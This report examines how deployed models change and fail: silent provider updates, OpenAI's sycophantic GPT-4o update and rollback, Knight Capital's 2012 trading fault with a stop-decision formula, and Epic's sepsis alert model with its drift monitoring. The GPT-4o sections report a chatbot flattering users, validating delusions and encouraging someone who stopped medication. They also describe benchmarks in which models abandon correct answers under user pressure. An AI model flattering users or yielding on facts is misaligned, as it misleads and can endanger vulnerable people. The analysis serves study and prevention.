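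### What providers disclose

A customer would need fewer tests if providers announced their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model developers on what an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary API access. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little.

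All nine developers offer model names with a version or date, and eight keep a public changelog. The changelogs cover launches and prices better than changes in an existing model's behaviour. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the nine publish safety measurements, but none lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one it tested. The hosting company Replicate does part of this by labelling each deployed version with a code calculated from its contents and letting customers keep sending requests to that exact version.

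Outside testing can also breach a developer's terms. Six of the nine developers forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for good-faith testing in the public interest, which would help researchers but perhaps not a firm that tests for its own business.

They also propose three triggers for disclosure. A marked change in capabilities would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, the routing or the reasoning budget, would go into a public log within a fixed time. The component rule would have covered the length limit and the load-balancing change of August 29. Anthropic could not have announced the routing error or the deletion bug, because it did not know about them. But customers could have compared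 the dated log with their own records, and some might have noticed that their answers got worse on the day the load balancing changed.

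## Undoing a change: GPT-4o in 2025 and Knight Capital in 2012

Anthropic ended several of the Claude faults by reversing the change that had caused them. Operators like this remedy because they can use it before they understand the fault, as long as they know which change to undo. But it only works if the old version was sound and still works with the systems around it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but the earlier version it restored also flattered them. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital removed new code from seven servers during an emergency, which spread a fault from one server to all eight. Knight's software did not use AI, but its staff had to make the same kind of decision in minutes, and a regulator published the details.

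### How user ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. An April update made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily and praised them too much. According to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

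OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in the final stage of training a model. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips once the ratings exceed a third of the total, so a developer can unintentionally train a model to flatter users by adjusting a weight.

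OpenAI's account fits this pattern. In what it called an early assessment, the company said the changes in the update weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on model training, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. This is plausible because people asking about their own plans have a stake in the answer.

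The system prompt also played a part. The software developer Willison (2025) published a comparison of the prompt before and after the first repair. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, and an OpenAI employee wrote that the launch prompt had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI could edit the prompt quickly, but the update had also changed the model's weights, and undoing that change meant replacing the model.

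### Why OpenAI launched the update

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety tests and has experts talk to the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The April update did well on both the evaluations and the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and that more of them came back each day.

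The A/B test was weak evidence against sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test checked, among other things, whether users gave more thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers deserved it.

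The experts judged the model by using it, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specific doubts. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel about sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before launch and lacked only a way to measure it.

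OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's release process had no such test, so the managers had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. They chose the numbers, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It would have been better to treat the testers' impressions as a sign of a possible problem that the numbers did not measure. Holding the update back to test for flattery would have delayed it briefly and exposed no additional users.

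### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, completed it on Friday, and then spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. Users complained almost immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples they posted. In one, ChatGPT praised a person who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, expecting this to remove much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI had taken about three days to detect the problem and less than one to decide how to respond, and it finished the rollback on Tuesday, April 29.

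The prompt change was a sensible first move because it was quick and easy to reverse and didn't interfere with the slower repair. But its effect was limited. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for a later model, that prompts influence a model's output less than further training does.

OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, because it expected the effects to be subtle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the new version had improved "intelligence and personality". Users could tell from the post that something had changed, but it gave them no reason to distrust the model's praise.

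The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG looked balanced compared with HH, the version it replaced, which is the usual problem with judging a model against a reference that changes.

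If the problem began with GG, it was about a month old when OpenAI acted. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into the emails, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

This also makes the harm hard to attribute. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The article describes trouble throughout the spring and summer, while HH was fully live for only a few days. The cases are therefore better evidence about the models that people used for months than about HH, and case reports can't establish how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

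### Whether OpenAI's repairs worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to give its expert testers more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that nobody outside the company could confirm whether it had kept these promises.

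For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures. If the same automated grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, some of the drop in test scores may have come from GPT-5 learning to suit that grader.

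Outside testing supports this. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website for 20 turns per conversation. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery, escalation and treating a delusion as true) per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and seldom pushed back.

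The researchers also used GPT-5 as a grader, so they must have tested GPT-4o months after the rollback. The threefold gap is therefore evidence that the rollback left much of the problem in place and that retraining removed more of it. The exact ratio is uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately. GPT-4o also behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, and one API endpoint reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart.

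The problem persisted in longer conversations after GPT-5's release. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave up the correct position on 25 of 100 questions with false premises within five turns, and on 65 within 25. (On two of them it had not stated the correct position to begin with.) The other three commercial models did worse, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way on 97. Few people argue for 25 turns, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But a release test that stopped after five turns would have missed more than half the failures, and the worst cases in the newspaper investigation involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

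It is less clear how much sycophancy harms the average user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average. The researchers attribute this to the advice containing enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit. The tasks were bounded and mostly economic, so the finding is reassuring about everyday advice but is little evidence about people in a mental health crisis.

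The participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, while OpenAI's A/B testers had preferred HH. Perhaps the researchers made their chatbot too sycophantic, or perhaps people want less flattery when making a decision. If users do reward mild flattery, the incentive that produced HH remains. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

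### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The main public record of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

The fault lay in a router, a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, any order that reached the old function would make it send child orders without stopping.

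In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on August 1. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag would now run the new code on seven servers but still switch on Power Peg on the eighth.

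At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, so Knight had about 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At OpenAI in July 2026, by contrast, the company judged that early alerts did not need a stop.

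After the market opened, the router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and stopping the orders. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the trading limits and lagged when volume was high. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from.

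The fault was large enough to detect without subtle statistics. The router made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, and the SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also had a warning the year before, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data on a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send bad orders too.

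During the emergency, Knight's technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They had reason to suspect it, since the trouble had started on the first day of the new programme. But customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers as well. The older version had been harmless only while no order used the flag. The SEC doesn't say when the staff removed the code or how much this added to the loss.

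Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by an engineer who runs web systems, cautions against treating the SEC's order as a postmortem. The SEC's job was to list broken rules, so the order leaves out what the staff knew minute by minute, what they tried first and what they did well. The 97 emails are easy to pick out as a warning once the outcome is known. The objection is fair and limits what anyone can say about individual decisions, but it matters less for the missing controls, because Knight already lacked guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system before August 1. Knight accepted a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

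### A rule for when to stop

Such guidance can start from a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *L* the loss from waiting one more minute, and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Suppose that one more minute would settle whether the fault is real. If it is, the operator will have to stop in any case, so the table shows only the costs that depend on the choice:

| | Fault is real (probability *p*) | False alarm (probability 1 − *p*) |
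|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | *S* |
| Wait one minute | *L* | 0 |

Stopping now costs (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and waiting costs *pL*. The operator should therefore stop when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If a needless stop would have cost $2 million (an invented figure, unrelated to the account limit), Knight should have stopped trading once the chance of a fault passed 2 / (2 + 10.2), or about 16%, even though the suspicion would probably have been wrong. Staff who wait until they are fairly sure of a fault are acting as if a needless stop cost as much as letting a real fault continue.

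Nobody at Knight knew *L* that morning. Staff could see the positions, which grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, but had to guess the cost of closing them. If closing them had cost 1% of their value, *L* would have been about $1.5 million and the threshold nearly 60%. The eventual loss was about 7% of the positions, which gives the 16% threshold. The average also hides any change in speed, and losses may have mounted faster after staff removed the new code. A firm can estimate these costs and write down a limit more reliably on a quiet day than during an emergency.

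### What the rule leaves out

The assumption that a minute will settle the question is usually too generous. If finding out takes *n* minutes and the loss continues at the same rate, waiting costs *pnL* and the threshold falls to *S* / (*S* + *nL*). With Knight's average loss, the operator should stop when the probability of a real fault exceeds these values:

| Cost of a needless stop | Answer in 1 minute | Answer in 10 minutes | Answer in 45 minutes |
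|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $2 million | 16% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| $20 million | 66% | 16% | 4% |

A longer investigation would also prolong a needless stop, so a fair comparison requires moving down the table as well as to the right. Even so, slow diagnosis is a reason to stop sooner. If the operator would learn nothing by waiting, the choice is between stopping the system and letting it run on, and the operator should count the whole expected loss from letting it run on.

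OpenAI learned something from its two days of watching, because complaints arrived quickly. But it had already given the update to everyone on a service with about 500 million weekly users, and it could have learned much the same from a fraction of them. Holding a rollout at a small share of traffic lowers *L* while operators gather evidence, although a rare fault may take longer to show up in a small group.

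The formula also treats a $460 million loss as exactly 46 times as bad as a $10 million loss. For a firm with limited capital, the last millions lost can do far more damage than the first. The loss left Knight with serious capital problems, and its parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO the following July. Other losses can't be reversed with money. OpenAI could restore an older model within a day, but the rollback did nothing for a user who had already stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement. Where such harm is possible, an operator should stop at a lower probability than the formula gives, or set a fixed limit that nobody may trade off against revenue.

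Finally, the rule assumes that the stop works. Knight's staff instead tried to repair the system while it was running. Suppose a repair stops the loss with probability *q* and otherwise multiplies the loss per minute by *k*. Attempting it lowers the expected loss per minute only if (1 − *q*)*k* is less than 1, so *q* must exceed 1 − 1/*k*. Removing the new code could have spread the fault from one server to eight. If the servers shared the orders equally, *k* would be 8, and the staff would have needed to be more than 87.5% sure of their diagnosis. They could hardly have been that sure while still looking for the cause.

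Knight could have disconnected the router from the market without first diagnosing the fault. This would have interrupted customers' trading and left Knight holding the shares it had already bought, but it could not have switched on Power Peg on any other server. The staff could then have tested removing the new code on a server that was no longer sending orders.

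## Hospital sepsis alerts: slow drift and late evidence

Hospital staff can't watch the quality of sepsis alerts in real time the way Knight Capital's staff could watch their unwanted positions grow from the minute the market opened. They learn whether an alert was right hours or days later, if at all, and the treatment that follows an alert can change whether it appears to have been right.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but many patients with a fever or a fast pulse do not have sepsis. A sepsis prediction model calculates a risk score from data in a patient's electronic record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who should reassess the patient and decide whether to order tests or start treatment.

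Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. As the operator, the hospital can set the alert threshold, choose who receives the alerts and switch them off, but it could not retrain the first version, whose coefficients were fixed.

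### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

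| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Alert rate | Share of all stays that the model flagged | 18% |

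Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Doctors also learned little new from the model. It flagged about 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. An alert could have helped most for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged 183 of them over the whole period, or roughly one every two days.

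Epic disputed the findings. It said customers could find accuracy figures and training details on its private website, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A Michigan researcher conceded in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

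Both sets of figures could therefore be correct, but a hospital needs to know how well the model works before its doctors have noticed sepsis. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which counting only scores from before treatment began lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

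Michigan's result was not unusual either. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65 in a review by Northwell Health researchers of studies up to August 2025. The figure varies widely between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

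### Why Michigan switched the alerts off in 2020

Michigan had paused its alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation appeared. Nurses had reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day:

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
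|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Nobody had changed the model, but hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the cancellations had only removed patients who would not have triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from additional alerts.

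Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. A weekly chart with a fixed reference of 9% might have shown the change a week or two earlier, if Michigan's figures followed the average. But the hospital could not have learned from the chart whether the extra alerts were wrong. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have identified patients who were deteriorating. Even so, hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, so a nurse responding to an accurate alert about a patient with COVID-19 could have followed the wrong checklist.

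After the pause, Michigan resumed using the first version of the model to trigger alerts. It was doing so when it adopted the second version in late 2024, even though its own researchers had shown that the first performed poorly.

### How the revised model performs

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the original formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases:

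| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's new version outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The results are also consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for the new version, so the redesign addresses the criticism better than Epic's 2021 reply did.

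The last column of the table shows a limit to this success. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The model gives no usable warning for these patients, who made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

If a hospital with patients like Michigan's used Emory's threshold of 37, it would flag far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with a suitable threshold, staff would still get 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours.

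Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024, so clinicians never saw the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead, but it also flagged 21% of all 198,494 encounters. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers report no significant loss of performance when they count only scores from before clinicians acted. However, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting at the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The new version depends less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but perhaps more than the headline result suggests.

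Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, almost three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. For those organisations, replacing the weak model has taken far longer than discovering its weakness did.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure after launch

A hospital has to wait for enough sepsis cases before it can tell whether its model is getting worse. Suppose it monitors sensitivity with CUSUM and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 sepsis cases. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% would then take about 340 cases. Michigan had eight cases a day in the 2021 study, so it would need six weeks. A hospital with one case a day would need eleven months.

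Each case also needs a label. Sepsis has no single conclusive test, so researchers and regulators use rules that combine laboratory results, test orders and treatment. Dutta and colleagues applied three such rules to the same patients:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Positive predictive value at a threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
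| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

If a hospital changed its definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to Adult Sepsis Event, the positive predictive value of its alerts would drop by almost half, with no change in the model or the patients. If doctors or coders gradually changed how they record infections, a similar drop could happen slowly and look like drift in the model.

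The hardest problem is that alerts change outcomes. An invented hospital has 10,000 patients, and 500 of them will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. Its model flags 1,000 patients, including 300 of the 500. If clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent some of these deteriorations, the hospital's records will show the following:

| Share of deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
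|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 60% | 30% |
| Half | 150 | 200 | 43% | 15% |
| Four-fifths | 60 | 200 | 23% | 6% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but it looks worse the more patients it helps. A model that had become less accurate could produce the same records as the middle row. If only 350 patients were at risk, the model flagged 150 of them, and treatment helped none of those, the hospital would again count 150 deteriorations among flagged patients and 200 among the rest. An operator looking only at these numbers could withdraw a model that was saving lives or keep one that was useless.

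Good accuracy figures don't prove that an alert benefits patients either. *Sepsis-3* counts a case only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treats is not counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version went live. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a worse possibility, in which a model stays accurate because acting on its predictions harms patients. For example, doctors might give up early on patients with a poor predicted outcome, who then die as predicted.

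### Correcting for treatment

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Their formula for the corrected positive predictive value is:

PPV = *P*(*D*|*A*) − *CE* / *P*(*A*)

Here *P*(*D*|*A*) is the observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate, *P*(*A*) is the share of patients flagged, and *CE* is the model's causal effect on the overall rate of deterioration. In the middle row of the example, the alerts prevented 150 deteriorations among 10,000 patients, so *CE* is −0.015. The corrected value is 0.15 + 0.015/0.10, or 30%, which is the right answer.

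The operator can't observe *CE* directly, so the researchers estimate it from treatment rates. Suppose the hospital treated 4% of patients before the alerts and 9% afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points on average. The extra 5% of patients treated, multiplied by 0.30, gives the reduction of 0.015. But if the hospital wrongly believed that treatment lowered the risk by only 20 points, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 25% and might conclude that the model's performance had declined.

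In the researchers' simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. The method assumes that the hospital knows every important reason why some patients are treated and others are not, which nobody can verify. It also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

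A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding alerts from a random group of patients and measuring accuracy in that group. This is easiest to justify before anyone has shown that the alerts help. Once the alerts are part of normal care, withholding them may put patients at risk.

A simpler check is to count deteriorations among unflagged patients. If the model affects care only through its alerts, treatment prompted by the alerts cannot change this number, which is why that column of the table stays at 200. If it rose to 300, the hospital would have good reason to investigate, although sicker patients could also explain the rise.

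### Retraining on altered records

Operators often retrain a model when its accuracy falls, but in the invented hospital this could make things worse. Suppose the hospital alerts staff to any patient whose risk exceeds 20%. The flagged patients' true risk without extra treatment is 30%, but the alerts prevent half of the deteriorations, so the records show a rate of 15%. A model retrained on those records would estimate these patients' risk at about 15%, below the threshold, and stop flagging them. Clinicians would stop giving the extra treatment, and 150 more patients would deteriorate. The next retraining might restore the alerts, but only because the new records would include the harm to those patients.

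*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem in general terms. Researchers at Mount Sinai and Michigan later simulated it with 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, using models that predicted kidney injury and death. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that retraining could help at first and then degrade the model further. Using one model could also degrade another. If sepsis alerts prevent deaths, the link between early signs of sepsis and dying becomes weaker in the records, and a new model for predicting death will learn that weaker link.

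The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a model influenced. This would be useful for Epic's second version, because hospitals train it on data from their own past patients. All four systems in the 2026 study had used the first version for alerts, so any training data from those years would include patients whose treatment the alerts had changed. The first version was so weak that its effect on the data may have been small, but a better model would distort the data more.

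Giving the model data on which patients were treated does not reliably solve the problem. Doctors treat the patients they think are sickest, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for patients whom treatment has made safer.

### Alert fatigue and the cost of switching off

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. If staff respond to 80% of alerts, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases leads to action in 48% of them. The hospital could lower the threshold so that the model flags 82% of cases, but if the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 50%, staff would act in only 41%.

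These response rates are invented. The study of 24 hospitals counted alerts rather than responses, and Mass General Brigham's clinicians saw no alerts. The evidence for fatigue with Epic's model is therefore indirect, and consists of the nurses' complaints at Michigan and the large number of false alarms. A hospital can measure its own response rate by recording how often staff reassess a patient soon after an alert. It could also silence repeat alerts for eight hours. In the 2026 study, this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

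Switching the alerts off may also lead to more deaths, though nobody knows how many. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of many kinds of alert, pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts. About 14% of the patients in those studies died. At that rate, Michigan's 240 sepsis cases a month would include about 34 deaths, and losing a 19% benefit would add about six during a month's pause.

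That is probably far too high for the first version of Epic's model. In the 2021 study, it flagged only about 17 patients a month who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to 4% higher mortality. If alerts brought treatment forward by three hours for all 17, they would prevent about one death every three or four months. The only study to suggest that Epic's model saves lives compared patients before and after its introduction. The study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, so mortality may have appeared to fall because the hospital began recording milder cases.

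Leaving the alerts on also took up nurses' time when they were urgently needed elsewhere. If each alert took a nurse ten minutes, the 1,363 daily alerts in the third week of the pandemic would have used more than nine hours of work per hospital per day. On these rough figures, Michigan's decision to pause the alerts looks reasonable.

Missed cases matter more once staff rely on the alerts, because nurses who take the absence of an alert as reassurance, rather than checking every patient themselves, may miss them too. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position should be ready to return to manual screening before it pauses a model. It can also limit the alerts to places where they work best. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90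 in the emergency department but only 0.76 in intensive care.

### Trials of drift monitoring

Because reliable outcomes take so long to arrive, some researchers look for drift without them. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025). They trained a model to predict death within two weeks, then compared its predictions in a moving 14-day window with those in the reference data. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic closely related to the energy distance used to compare chatbot answers.

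The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. With these shifts, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a more sensitive heart test produced no detectable shift. The monitor found no shift from COVID-19 when the researchers pooled the whole pandemic period, but it detected one in April 2020 when they used the 14-day windows.

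Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. This is limited evidence about live systems, because the researchers simulated deployment on old records. No doctor had acted on the predictions, so the model had not influenced any outcomes. A hospital that retrained a live model in the same way would be using records altered by doctors' responses to the model's predictions.

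In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) also monitored the people who use the software. They ran two commercial programs for reading chest X-rays on past images from two trusts in the UK's National Health Service. They used a CUSUM chart, adjusted for age and sex, to look for a doubling or halving of the odds that a program would report each finding, and found few changes. They could report these results for only one trust because the platform at the other had deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted it.

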